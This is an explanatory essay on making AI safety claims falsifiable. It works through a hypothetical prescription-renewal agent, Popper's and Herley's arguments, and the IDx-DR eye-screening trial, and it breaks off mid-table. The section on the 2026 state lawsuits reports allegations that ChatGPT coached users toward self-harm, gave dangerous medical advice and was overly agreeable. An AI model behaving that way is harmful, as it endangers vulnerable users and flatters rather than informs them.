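# Writing Falsifiable Safety Claims for AI Systems

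## What a safety claim is and what it means to test one

A safety claim is a statement that a system keeps a named harm within a limit under stated conditions. Operators of reactors, railways and oil platforms have long had to defend such statements, and makers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write them too. Some of these statements commit the maker to something an observer could check. Many do not. Suppose that a clinic uses an AI agent to renew repeat prescriptions. The supplier could describe the agent in either of these ways:

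- The renewal agent is safe.
- Version 2.1 of the renewal agent, in the set-up that the supplier delivered, renews a medicine despite a contraindication in the patient's record in at most 1 of every 1,000 requests from the clinic's adult patients.

A contraindication is a condition, or another medicine, that makes a drug dangerous for a particular patient. Clinicians could contradict the longer sentence by reviewing several thousand of that version's renewals for those patients and finding wrong ones at a rate well above 1 in 1,000. It is harder to describe an observation that would contradict the shorter sentence. If the agent renews a blood thinner for a patient with a bleeding ulcer, the supplier can still defend the sentence by answering that no system is perfect, or that the doctor should have caught the error.

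### The basic terms

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as looking up a patient's record and sending an order to a pharmacy. Most of the other terms come from older branches of safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the clinic, the hazard is a renewal that goes out despite a contraindication, and the harm is the bleed that may follow. Often no harm follows, because the pharmacist notices the error or the patient is lucky. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

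The EU's AI Act defines risk the same way but covers more kinds of harm. *Article 3* on the European Commission's site includes breaches of fundamental rights law among the serious incidents an AI system can cause. A claim about an agent that screens job applicants could therefore specify unfair rejection as the harm, which the engineers' definition leaves out.

ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. They advise drafters to avoid "safe" as a descriptive adjective, because readers tend to take it as an assurance of no risk at all. Somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and in a safety claim that decision appears as the limit, which is the highest rate or severity of harm the claim allows.

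A control is anything meant to make a hazard rarer or less harmful, such as a filter that compares each renewal with the patient's allergies, or a nurse who reviews the doubtful cases. The configuration is the model version together with its instructions, tools, permissions, data sources and controls. The configuration matters more for AI than for most machines. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a literature review led from Australia's science agency CSIRO, points out that prompts, retrieved documents, tool interfaces and users' workflows all shape a model's behaviour, so nobody can assess its safety apart from the system around it.

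Intended use is the task, users and setting for which the maker offers the system. Under the AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" depends on promotional and sales materials as well as the instructions for use, so a brochure showing the renewal agent handling a child's prescription would be relevant to whether the intended use includes children.

### The safety case

A safety claim is only an assertion until a safety case supports it. UL 4600, the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2020), was written with self-driving vehicles in mind and requires a safety case for conformance. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, give the standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". A case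 applies only to the application and environment it covers, so a good case for a driverless taxi in a dry, sunny city does not show that the same car is safe in snow.

Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into three layers. The claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. The evidence, such as test results or field logs, establishes facts that people can trust. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the easiest layer to leave out. Suppose the supplier ran the renewal agent on 5,000 old requests and found two wrong renewals. This evidence supports the claim only if the old requests resemble the ones the clinic will receive, the reviewers would have recognised a wrong renewal, and the clinic is running the configuration that the supplier tested. These conditions belong to the argument, and a critic can dispute any of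 them without disputing the count.

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The idea was that a regulator should set the goal and the operator, who knows the plant best, should show how the plant meets it. The method's record is mixed. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to how a safety case can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues favour the method, but concede that industries have adopted it because it looks sensible and that there is no conclusive evidence that it is useful.

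### What it takes to refute a claim

The idea that a serious claim must be open to refutation comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who compared Einstein's theory of relativity with the psychology of Freud and Adler. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, and Arthur Eddington's observations in 1919 could have shown that it does not. Popper thought the psychologists could explain any human behaviour, so no behaviour could count against their theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that a theory is scientific only if it is incompatible with some possible observation. A theory that meets this condition is called falsifiable, and it may still be true.

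A universal statement such as "All As are X" means there is no A that isn't X. A single A that isn't X therefore refutes it, but no number of confirming cases can prove it.

Popper acknowledged that refutation is messier in practice, because an apparent counterexample may come from a faulty measurement. For example, the renewal that looked wrong may trace back to an allergy that a receptionist typed into the wrong record. Somebody has to decide whether to accept the observation. Popper compared that decision to a jury's verdict, which follows rules but can still be overturned by a court. He also wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", and he criticized the Marxists for changing their theory to fit the evidence when its predictions failed. A supplier does much the same if it hears of a wrong renewal and only then announces that patients with two doctors were never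 in scope.

Many claims about AI systems concern rates, and a single counterexample cannot refute a claim about a rate. One wrong renewal does not contradict "at most 1 in 1,000", since that claim allows for occasional wrong renewals. Strictly speaking, no finite run of renewals contradicts it, because even a long streak of failures has some tiny probability when the true rate is low. Popper conceded this about probability statements in general. He proposed, as a decision about method, to treat extremely improbable outcomes as ruled out and to give up the hypothesis if they keep appearing.

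For a safety claim, that decision is a rule that the claimant fixes before looking at the data. Suppose the claimant will check 1,000 of the renewal agent's renewals and withdraw the claim if four or more are wrong. Four or more wrong renewals would then be the falsifying condition, an observation named in advance that obliges the claimant to withdraw the claim. If the true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, chance alone will produce four or more errors in about 2% of such checks, so the rule seldom rejects an agent that meets its limit. (With a threshold of three, the figure would be about 8%.) But an agent with twice the permitted rate would fail the check only about one time in seven. Passing is therefore weak support for the claim, and a supplier who wants strong support has to collect enough data to make every rate above the limit implausible.

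### Three forms of claim

What counts as a refutation depends on the form of the claim. For example, a supplier might claim that the renewal agent never orders a controlled drug such as morphine. One genuine order would refute that claim, but testing cannot establish it, so the support has to come largely from a mechanism. If the agent's pharmacy account has no permission to order controlled drugs, an inspector can check this restriction and try to get round it. If the only barrier is that the model has learned to refuse, a clever or merely odd request might get past it, so the supplier would do better to state a rate.

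A claim of the form "at most this rate" needs a statistical test, and sometimes data that no single user has. Koopman and Kane imagine a budget of one incident of a particular type per 100 million kilometres of driving. If one car has such an incident, it may be the one the budget allows or part of a trend, and only the history of the whole fleet can show which. This is one reason they want each such claim to have a safety performance indicator, which is a measured quantity with a threshold.

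A claim of "no worse than this comparator" is useful when nobody can say what absolute rate would be acceptable but an existing practice can serve as the standard. For example, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-cancer screening trial in Sweden that randomised 105,934 women. It compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. ReachMD reported that the investigators set a 20% margin in advance, so the rate with AI could be up to a fifth higher and still count as no worse. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval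 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

A test of the difference between the two groups could refute this claim. The comparison group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, so the margin allows a rate of up to roughly 2.1 with AI. The claim would have failed if the rate with AI had been clearly above that limit, while a much smaller trial could easily have been inconclusive. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that this difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI is no worse on interval cancers, but not that it is better.

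Flaws in a comparator carry over to any claim based on the comparison. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often measure AI systems against human or automated comparators that nobody formally certified, and that comparative claims in the 112 studies they reviewed frequently lacked a numerical threshold. Without a margin, "no worse than a human" may mean only that a test found no significant difference, which is nearly always the result when the test is small enough.

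Lee and colleagues themselves sort claims along another line, by what the safety is supposed to rest on:

- *Assertion-based* claims state that a system is safe, either outright or relative to a comparator.
- *Constraint-based* claims hold only within certain operating limits, for instance text-only input from authorised employees.
- *Capability-based* claims rest on something the system cannot do, whether because its designers cut it off (no internet connection) or because of the model's own dispositions (no tasks begun without an instruction).

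The types overlap by design, and a single claim can belong to all of them. Capability-based claims are mostly "never" claims. Constraints can go with any form of claim, and they determine which observations count. For example, a failure on an audio file doesn't refute a claim about text. Assertion-based claims need the most care. One of the review's examples is a system that is "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". This specifies a use and a setting but no harm or limit, so no observation could refute it as written. The review treats such a sentence as a placeholder for more specific subclaims, which is reasonable as long as somebody writes them.

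### Who writes safety claims and who relies on them

The maker usually writes the claim, because it has the test results and knows the configuration. The AI Act calls the maker the provider, and calls an organisation that uses the system under its own authority the deployer. The clinic is a deployer. Before it buys the system, it needs to check whether the provider's claim covers its patients and set-up. If it later rewrites the agent's instructions or connects another database, it may need a claim of its own. Regulators check the safety case for gaps before they approve a system, and auditors review it again as versions change. Users have the most at stake, but a patient who asks for a renewal will probably never open the safety case, and depends on the clinic and the regulator to have read it properly.

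## Why "the agent is safe" cannot be tested

A patient who never reads the safety case may still see the supplier's brochure, which has room for little more than "the renewal agent is safe." Nobody can test that claim as written, because a tester wouldn't know what to measure.

### The missing terms

Before checking the sentence, a clinic would have to ask the supplier at least six questions:

- Which agent, and in which configuration?
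- For whom?
- Doing what?
- Against which harm?
- How often may the harm happen?
- Until when does the claim hold?

Whether the agent counts as safe depends on the answers. Suppose version 2.1, as delivered, renews a medicine despite a contraindication in 0.4 of every 1,000 requests from adults during its first six months. If the clinic tolerates 1 in 1,000, the agent is safe by that standard. Each row below changes one answer and keeps the others the same. All the figures are invented.

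| Question | An answer that makes the agent safe | An answer that makes it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | Version 2.1 as delivered: 0.4 errors per 1,000 | Version 2.1 after the clinic turns off the allergy filter: 6 per 1,000 |
| For whom? | Adults: 0.4 per 1,000 | Children: 5 per 1,000 |
| Doing what? | Renewing old prescriptions: 0.4 per 1,000 | Starting new medicines: 7 per 1,000 |
| Against which harm? | Renewals despite a contraindication: 0.4 per 1,000 | Refusals of a medicine the patient needs: 15 per 1,000 |
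| How often? | At most 1 in 1,000: 0.4 is within the limit | At most 1 in 10,000: 0.4 per 1,000 is four times the limit |
| Until when? | First six months: 0.4 per 1,000 | Second year, with an outdated list of drug interactions: 3 per 1,000 |

A supplier and a clinic can both call the agent safe in good faith, even if the supplier has the middle column in mind and the clinic assumes something from the right-hand column.

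"How often" also needs a unit. A patient who takes five medicines and renews each monthly makes 60 requests a year. If the agent makes 0.4 errors per 1,000 requests, spread evenly across patients, that patient has about a 2.4% chance of at least one wrong renewal in a year. The rate per request and the risk per patient describe the same agent, but the rate per request makes it look much safer.

### The strict and the loose reading

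Taken strictly, "the agent is safe" means that the agent will never harm anyone. A single patient injured by the agent would refute this claim, so it is falsifiable, but hardly any useful system would meet that standard. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) notes that absolute freedom from harm is rarely, if ever, possible for complex systems.

Oddly, the strict reading also means that a poor agent in one small practice can count as safe for longer than an excellent one in national use. An agent that makes 0.4 errors per 1,000 renewals has a 98% chance of making at least one error in a clinic that handles 10,000 renewals. An agent with a hundredth of that error rate would have only a 4% chance in the same clinic. But if its supplier sold it to 200 such clinics, it would handle 2 million renewals and make about eight errors. Most wrong renewals injure nobody, but the arithmetic for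 injuries works the same way with smaller numbers.

Taken loosely, "the agent is safe" means something like "acceptably safe in normal use", so the supplier can attribute any injury to misuse, an old version or a rare exception. Each of these explanations may be true, but because the supplier didn't commit to any of them beforehand, it can always offer another.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has given an answer of this kind. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, warned that the teen version of ChatGPT could give parents false confidence in its safety alerts. According to International Business Times UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*, OpenAI objected that some of the tests may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI may be right. If a safety claim specifies the controls and the date from which it applies, anyone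 can settle such a dispute by checking when the tests took place.

### Herley's argument about security

People who work in computer security have the same problem with the word "secure". Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, worked out the logic, which goes roughly like this:

1. Call a system secure if it will avoid bad outcomes from now on. It doesn't matter what counts as a bad outcome, as long as people recognise one when it happens.
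2. One bad outcome shows that the system is not secure.
3. No quiet period shows that it is secure, because the bad outcome may simply not have happened yet. Security in this sense is something that nobody can ever observe.
4. Now take the opposite claim, that the system is insecure and a bad outcome will happen. One bad outcome would prove it. But no quiet period can refute it, for the same reason as before, unless the speaker says by when the outcome will happen.

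Herley's example is the claim that somebody will guess a six-character password. Herley had used a six-letter, lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even that does not refute the claim.

The argument also applies to safety, because it depends only on nobody having observed the future. One practical difference is that attackers adapt, so a past without incidents is weak evidence of what they will do next. A clinic whose patients and configuration stay the same can reasonably infer the next six months' error rate from the last six months', because contraindications don't adapt. This supports claims about a rate over a stated period, but not the unqualified claim that the agent is "safe".

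Step 4 also applies to critics. If a critic says "the agent is unsafe" and means that it will hurt a patient sooner or later, no period without an injury, however long, can refute the claim. If the agent has already harmed a patient, the critic can point to that case, which proves the claim on the strict reading. Otherwise the critic also has to make a prediction that could fail, such as at least five wrong renewals in the clinic's next 1,000 requests. A count of four or fewer would refute that prediction.

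The same problem affects demands for particular controls. Suppose a critic says that no renewal agent is safe unless a pharmacist checks every order. To refute this, somebody would have to find an agent that is safe without those checks, but by step 3 nobody can observe that an agent is safe. Herley concludes that the list of required measures can only grow, because a new kind of attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify dropping one. He thinks this is how password advice became impossible to follow. Remembering 100 unique passwords of reasonable strength means memorising 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi.

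Weakening the claim to "a pharmacist makes the agent safer" doesn't by itself make it testable. If clinics with and without a pharmacist do equally well, the critic can reply that the pharmacist is there for an emergency that hasn't happened yet. Herley gives the example of ships with and without lifeboats, whose passengers have the same voyage unless the ship sinks.

Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. The pharmacist's check should make a difference when the agent has just made an error. To test this, the clinic could put 100 renewals known to be wrong into a practice queue and count how many the pharmacist stops. If the clinic's existing software stops exactly the same ones, the pharmacist's check adds nothing against errors of that type. Herley warns against vague conditions such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker", because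 nobody can show convincingly that they have been met.

### What the listener hears

Untestable as it is, "safe" still means something to the person who hears it. Kaas and Habli, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, approach the subject through the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice held that people in conversation assume they are cooperating towards a shared purpose, and derived four groups of maxims from this assumption:

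- *Quantity*: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- *Quality*: don't say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- *Relation*: be relevant.
- *Manner*: be clear, brief and orderly.

Kaas and Habli propose the maxims as a standard for conversations about the safety of AI systems. In their view, a good conversation convinces the listener that the system is safe "in whatever respect concerns" that listener, if it is in fact safe in that respect. They put relevance first, and what is relevant depends on the listener.

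The same maxims help explain how an unqualified "safe" misleads. Suppose a patient with kidney disease asks whether the renewal agent is safe, and the receptionist says yes. The patient assumes that the answer is relevant and so covers people with kidney disease, that the clinic has evidence for it, and that the receptionist would have mentioned any important exception. If the supplier left kidney patients out of its tests, the patient now believes something that nobody has checked. The receptionist may have meant only that the agent does well overall. Each listener fills in the six blanks with their own case, so people who read the same brochure can come away believing different claims.

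Specialists have less trouble with the word "safe" on its own because they already know the details it leaves out. Kaas and Habli's running example is a system that predicts when a patient in intensive care is ready to come off a ventilator. One developer might tell another that the system is safe because it scores 0.94 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect. That may be enough for two people on the same project, but a clinician would need to know what the score measures and how it relates to patients' safety.

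Kaas and Habli's model answers aren't always careful enough. In one imagined exchange, a patient asks how the clinician can be sure that the system will predict correctly in the patient's own case. The clinician says there are always risks, but expresses confidence that the system will get it right for this patient. Kaas and Habli approve of the answer as relevant. But tests of such a system support a claim about how often it is wrong across many patients, which is weaker than what the clinician promises. A relevant answer can easily go beyond the evidence, because people most want to know about their own case.

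### The state suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to CNA's *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, the states allege that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading users about ChatGPT's safety, and that it created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. Florida filed the first such suit in June.

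Most of the challenged statements are broad. Idaho's attorney general, quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public into believing that ChatGPT is a "safe, teen-appropriate tool that puts safety first". Arizona's attorney general uses almost the same words. These are the states' descriptions of OpenAI's message, so they don't establish what OpenAI said. Arizona also cites something more specific, ChatGPT's 13+ rating in Apple's App Store, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. The state reads the rating as a representation that profanity, sexual content, violence and similar content are infrequent.

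Florida's complaint challenges a LinkedIn advertisement in which, according to the trade publication PPC Land, OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections" built in. This is closer to a testable claim than anything in the other suits' descriptions. If OpenAI specified which protections it meant, one teenager's account with them turned off would refute "always-on".

The states allege that ChatGPT has coached users to harm themselves or others, reinforced delusions and given dangerous medical advice. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites other lawsuits. In one, parents say their teenage son died because ChatGPT told him a combination of drugs was safe. Arizona also accuses OpenAI of concealment for not disclosing features that make the chatbot "extraordinarily agreeable".

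Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October. The attorney general's announcement, which appears in The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), contrasts OpenAI's marketing of "a safe and reliable tool" with its alleged failure to protect Texans. The state alleges that the free version of ChatGPT does not verify users' ages, and that the paid version asks for an age without checking it. It wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT in Texas and impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. It also wants an independent evaluator to approve the safety of each new model before Texans can use it (Biometric Update, *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification*), and that evaluator would have to begin with the six questions.

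OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied to the eight states that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections, according to The Tribune's *Eight US states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* adds that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts in late 2025 and measurably reduced inappropriate responses in sensitive conversations.

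All of the states' charges remain allegations. Qazinform's *Eight US states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* stressed in October that Iowa's assertions were not findings by a court. In their 4 December discussion of the eight suits, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) likewise said that the states allege OpenAI marketed an unsafe product as safe.

In public, each side has tended to argue from one of the two readings. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, objects that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice". She treats each harmful answer as refuting the claim of safety. HPPR reports that Bird also quoted Altman's remark to Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and replied that the attorneys general refuse to accept that. Altman's view is a version of the engineers' idea of tolerable risk,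 but without a limit. "No system can be perfect" would be true whether ChatGPT had harmed ten teenagers or ten thousand. In their public statements, the states don't specify how rare harm would have to be before a chatbot deserved to be called safe, either.

The courts may not need such a number to decide whether OpenAI misled consumers, because a company can mislead them by keeping quiet about a risk it knows of, whatever the rate of harm. Vague claims can therefore still lead to legal action, and so can precise ones. US authorities have challenged the accuracy figures of Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, and Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of hospital records.

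### When a broad claim is defensible

Safety engineers make broad claims too. A typical safety case has a broad headline claim, which dozens of narrower claims may support. The headline is useful because a regulator has to approve or reject the system, and a nurse deciding whether to rely on the agent can't use forty separate error rates.

Kaas and Habli's discussion of lifts suggests why such a headline can be respectable. An engineer calls a lift safe because its cables can bear a hundred times any load it will carry. If someone else insisted on a thousand times, the two would disagree about the threshold. Once people set it, "safe" is short for "meets the threshold", which an inspector can check.

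A supplier can defend "the renewal agent is safe" as an abbreviation for narrower claims if it wrote those claims first, answered all six questions in each, and made them easy for anyone who reads the headline to find. It must also withdraw the headline if any of the claims fails. For example, if wrong renewals for adults exceed the limit, the supplier must stop calling the agent safe, even if every other claim still holds. A brochure that calls the agent safe without referring to the claims does not meet these conditions, however good the safety case in the supplier's files is.

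A harder case is a harm that none of the narrower claims covers. Suppose the agent stays within every limit but sends a patient's HIV prescription to the patient's employer. Herley discusses the same problem in security, where engineers define "secure" as meeting a list of goals. Anyone can check whether a system meets the list, but an attacker may cause a harm that no goal on it rules out. If the engineers then add a new goal, they concede that their aim had always been to prevent harm and that meeting the list wasn't enough.

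The supplier should decide in advance what "safe" means in the headline. If it means only that the listed claims hold, the leaked prescription doesn't refute the headline, but the supplier has to state in the brochure that the word covers nothing else. If it means that the agent does no unacceptable harm of any kind, the leak counts against the headline. In Herley's words, a claim can't be "immune to contradiction while making useful statements about experience". The narrower meaning is probably better for the clinic. If the headline were "Safe for renewing adults' prescriptions, within the limits listed overleaf", the staff could at least tell that nobody had tested the agent for leaks.

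## The parts of a testable claim, shown on an eye-screening system

A supplier that wants to list its limits overleaf can start from one sentence with ten blanks:

> For [intended use] in [population], [configuration] with [controls] keeps [hazard] within [limit]. This claim is based on [evidence], is subject to [limitations], and holds for [period of validity]. We will withdraw it if [falsifying conditions].

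IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, is a good example because its maker had to state most parts of a testable claim publicly. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. In April 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image.

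The entries below draw on the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces in full, and the current label from Digital Diagnostics, which sells the system. They also draw on a 2018 paper by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the trial that supported the authorisation.

| Slot | What it prevents | IDx-DR's entry |
|---|---|---|
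| Intended use | Relying on the system for a task nobody tested | Finding patients in primary care who have more than mild retinopathy and need an eye specialist |
| Population | Stretching good results to other people | Adults of 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
| Configuration | Lending one version's results to another | Software version 2.0.0, a Topcon NW400 camera, two photographs of each eye |
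| Hazard | Deciding afterwards what counts as a failure | The system clears a patient who has more than mild retinopathy |
| Limit | Calling any failure rate acceptable | It misses fewer than 25% of such patients, and wrongly flags fewer than 22.5% of the others |
| Controls | Crediting the software with what the clinic does | Operator training, an image-quality check, eye drops if photographs fail, referral if there is still no result |
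| Evidence | Bare assertion | A trial at ten US clinics, with an independent centre grading the patients' eyes |
| Limitations | Readers taking silence for coverage | No detection of glaucoma or other diseases; no patients with visual symptoms, pregnancy or past retinal treatment |
| Period of validity | Old results vouching for a changed system | Until a software change large enough to need a new FDA submission |
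| Falsifying conditions | Explaining failures away | In the trial, a confidence interval that reached down to either limit; in routine use, none |

"More than mild" would be as vague as "safe" without a named scale. The trial used the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study scale and counted a patient as diseased if either eye reached level 35 or had macular oedema, a swelling in the central part of the retina. The choice of standard can greatly change the result. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a validation of IDx-DR 2.0 on patients with type 2 diabetes in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System. The software detected 91% of those who needed referral under one grading standard and 68% under another, so a maker who left the standard out of the claim could quote either number.

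The label's exclusions follow the trial's almost line by line, as they should, but there are two differences. The label excludes pregnant patients, whom the trial's published criteria don't mention. The label also lacks the trial's rule that investigators could exclude anyone whose condition, in their opinion, precluded taking part. The registry entry, copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Multi-center Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*, gives unstable blood pressure as an example. A clinic following the label may therefore screen people whom the investigators would have excluded.

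The last two slots are the weakest. The FDA's summary gives no end date for the claim. It relies instead on a protocol that defines how large a software change must be before the maker has to go back to the agency. (IDx retested version 2.3 on participants from the same trial, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*.) The protocol covers new software, but it wouldn't catch a change in a clinic's patients or staff. The summary also sets no error rate in routine use that would oblige anyone to withdraw the claim, so the only numerical falsifying conditions are those of the trial.

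### What the trial found

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 patients. Existing clinic staff, who had never photographed an eye, operated the camera after four hours of training. Once they had a result from the software, a certified photographer took wider images of the same patient's eyes with a different camera, and a scan of retinal thickness. Readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded these images without knowing the software's result.

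IDx paid for the trial, and the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, was its lead investigator, as the University of Iowa's *FDA’s first clearance of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2018) acknowledges. A contractor therefore locked the software before the first patient arrived and kept IDx from accessing the system or the results until the database closed. Otherwise, a critic could have suspected that IDx adjusted the software during the trial.

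The trial produced complete data on 819 patients. The reading centre found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them. The software flagged 173 of these 198, a proportion called the sensitivity, and cleared 556 of the other 621, a proportion called the specificity. Each proportion has a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that the result leaves plausible.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
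|---|---|---|
| Patients classified correctly | 173 of 198 | 556 of 621 |
| Observed figure, from the FDA's summary | 87.4% (81.9–92.9%) | 89.5% (86.9–93.1%) |
| Adjusted figure, from the paper | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |
| Value the whole interval had to exceed | 75% | 77.5% |
| Value that only the estimate was compared with | 85% | 82.5% |

The paper's percentages differ from the FDA's mainly because of how the trial recruited patients. Partway through, the investigators began recruiting people with especially high blood sugar to collect enough cases of disease. This group made up 319 of the 819 patients, and 32% of them had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 19% of the rest. The statistical plan therefore called for correcting the specificity to what an ordinary group of patients would have shown, which raised it from 89.5% to 90.7%.

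The plan made no such correction for sensitivity, although the FDA's summary describes both figures as corrected. Sensitivity dropped from 87.4% to 87.2% because of an adjustment to the statistical model. For a single proportion, this adjustment works like adding half a detected patient and half a missed one, which gives 173.5 out of 199, or 87.2%.

The trial also measured how often the software could give a result, which it did for 819 of the 852 patients whom the reading centre graded, or 96.1% (94.6–97.3%). In a separate check on consistency, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and the result stayed the same for 23 of them. This suggests that the operators and cameras were consistent, but the results could still be wrong, because the software can repeat the same mistake.

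### What would have sunk the claim

The interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not show a sensitivity above 85%. A hurried reader of the paper's abstract might think it did, because the abstract prints ">85%" beside the sensitivity and lists it among the endpoints that the system exceeded.

The methods section gives the actual test. The investigators started from two null hypotheses, which are assumptions that a trial tries to reject: that the sensitivity was below 75%, and that the specificity was below 77.5%. The trial would succeed only if the data ruled out both. In practice, the lower end of each interval had to lie above its number, and both did comfortably. The figures of 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, the performance that the investigators used in working out how many patients they needed. The FDA's summary calls them performance thresholds,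 but for sensitivity only the point estimate cleared the threshold. (For specificity the whole interval did.)

IDx committed in advance to the claim that the system misses fewer than a quarter of the patients it should refer. The data supported a somewhat stronger claim, that it misses fewer than about 18% of them.

With 198 diseased patients, the same calculation gives a lower end of the interval of 75.1% for 161 detections and 74.6% for 160. The claim would therefore have failed if the software had missed 38 or more patients, and it missed 25. Specificity would have failed if the software had cleared fewer than about 500 of the 621. With 161 to 168 detections, the trial would have met its formal definition of success with an estimate below 85%, and the FDA would have had to decide whether to go by the estimate or the lower end of the interval.

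There are two arguments for a limit of 25%, which may sound lax for a disease that can blind people. The first is that ophthalmologists also miss many cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases on the same scale. The second is that the software did best where a miss would matter most. It flagged all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, and 47 of the 51 whose disease threatened their sight when the thickness scan counted towards the diagnosis.

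The FDA added that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch what an earlier one missed. This is the weakest of the three arguments because it assumes that patients come back. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. Anyone who relies on the next screening to make a miss tolerable should list it among the controls and check that it happens.

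### The 81 missing participants

Of the 81 patients without complete data, eight never finished the procedures. The remaining 73 did, but 40 of them lacked a grade from the reading centre and 33 lacked a result from the software. (The FDA's summary gives this split in one passage and 35 and 38 in another. With the second split, the share of usable images would be 95.6% instead of 96.1%.)

The 73 missing patients differed from the rest of the 892. Nearly half had a clouded lens or one that the readers couldn't grade, compared with a tenth of the patients in the analysis. Black patients made up 47% of the missing group and 28% of the analysed one, though the paper reports no significant difference by race. The accuracy figures therefore apply to people whose eyes are fairly easy to photograph.

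The investigators calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about all 40 patients without a grade. Sensitivity falls to 80.7%, with a reported interval of 76.7% to 84.2%, so the claim still holds. But that interval looks too narrow. Even if all 40 had the disease, there would be only 238 diseased patients, and a sensitivity of 80.7% in a group that size normally has a lower limit of about 75%. Whether the claim held would then depend on a fraction of a percentage point. This doesn't undermine the trial, since nobody expects the software to be wrong about all 40, but the margin is thinner than the paper suggests.

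Ten of the 33 patients without a result had more than mild retinopathy. The software didn't clear these ten, and under its label, the clinic should retest such patients at once or refer them to an eye specialist. If the clinic does that, their disease hasn't been missed. If it sends them home, they count as misses, and the sensitivity falls to 173 out of 208, or 83%. The sensitivity therefore depends on what the clinic does next, so the claim needs a separate slot for the controls.

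### A criterion that AEYE-DS missed

AEYE-DS, from AEYE Health, does the same job with the same camera. The FDA cleared it on 10 November 2022 under the number K221183 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*). AEYE Health's trial protocol, *Pivotal Prospective Clinical Trial to Demonstrate the Efficacy and Safety of AEYE-DS* (2021), set stricter conditions than IDx had. The lower end of the confidence interval had to reach 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, so point estimates above those thresholds would not be enough on their own.

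The company tested the software in two ways, with one photograph of each eye and with two. The results appear in the summary that it filed with the FDA, which Innolitics reproduces:

| | Lower limit required | One photograph per eye | Two photographs per eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82% | 93.0%, lower limit 83.3%: met | 94.7%, lower limit 85.6%: met |
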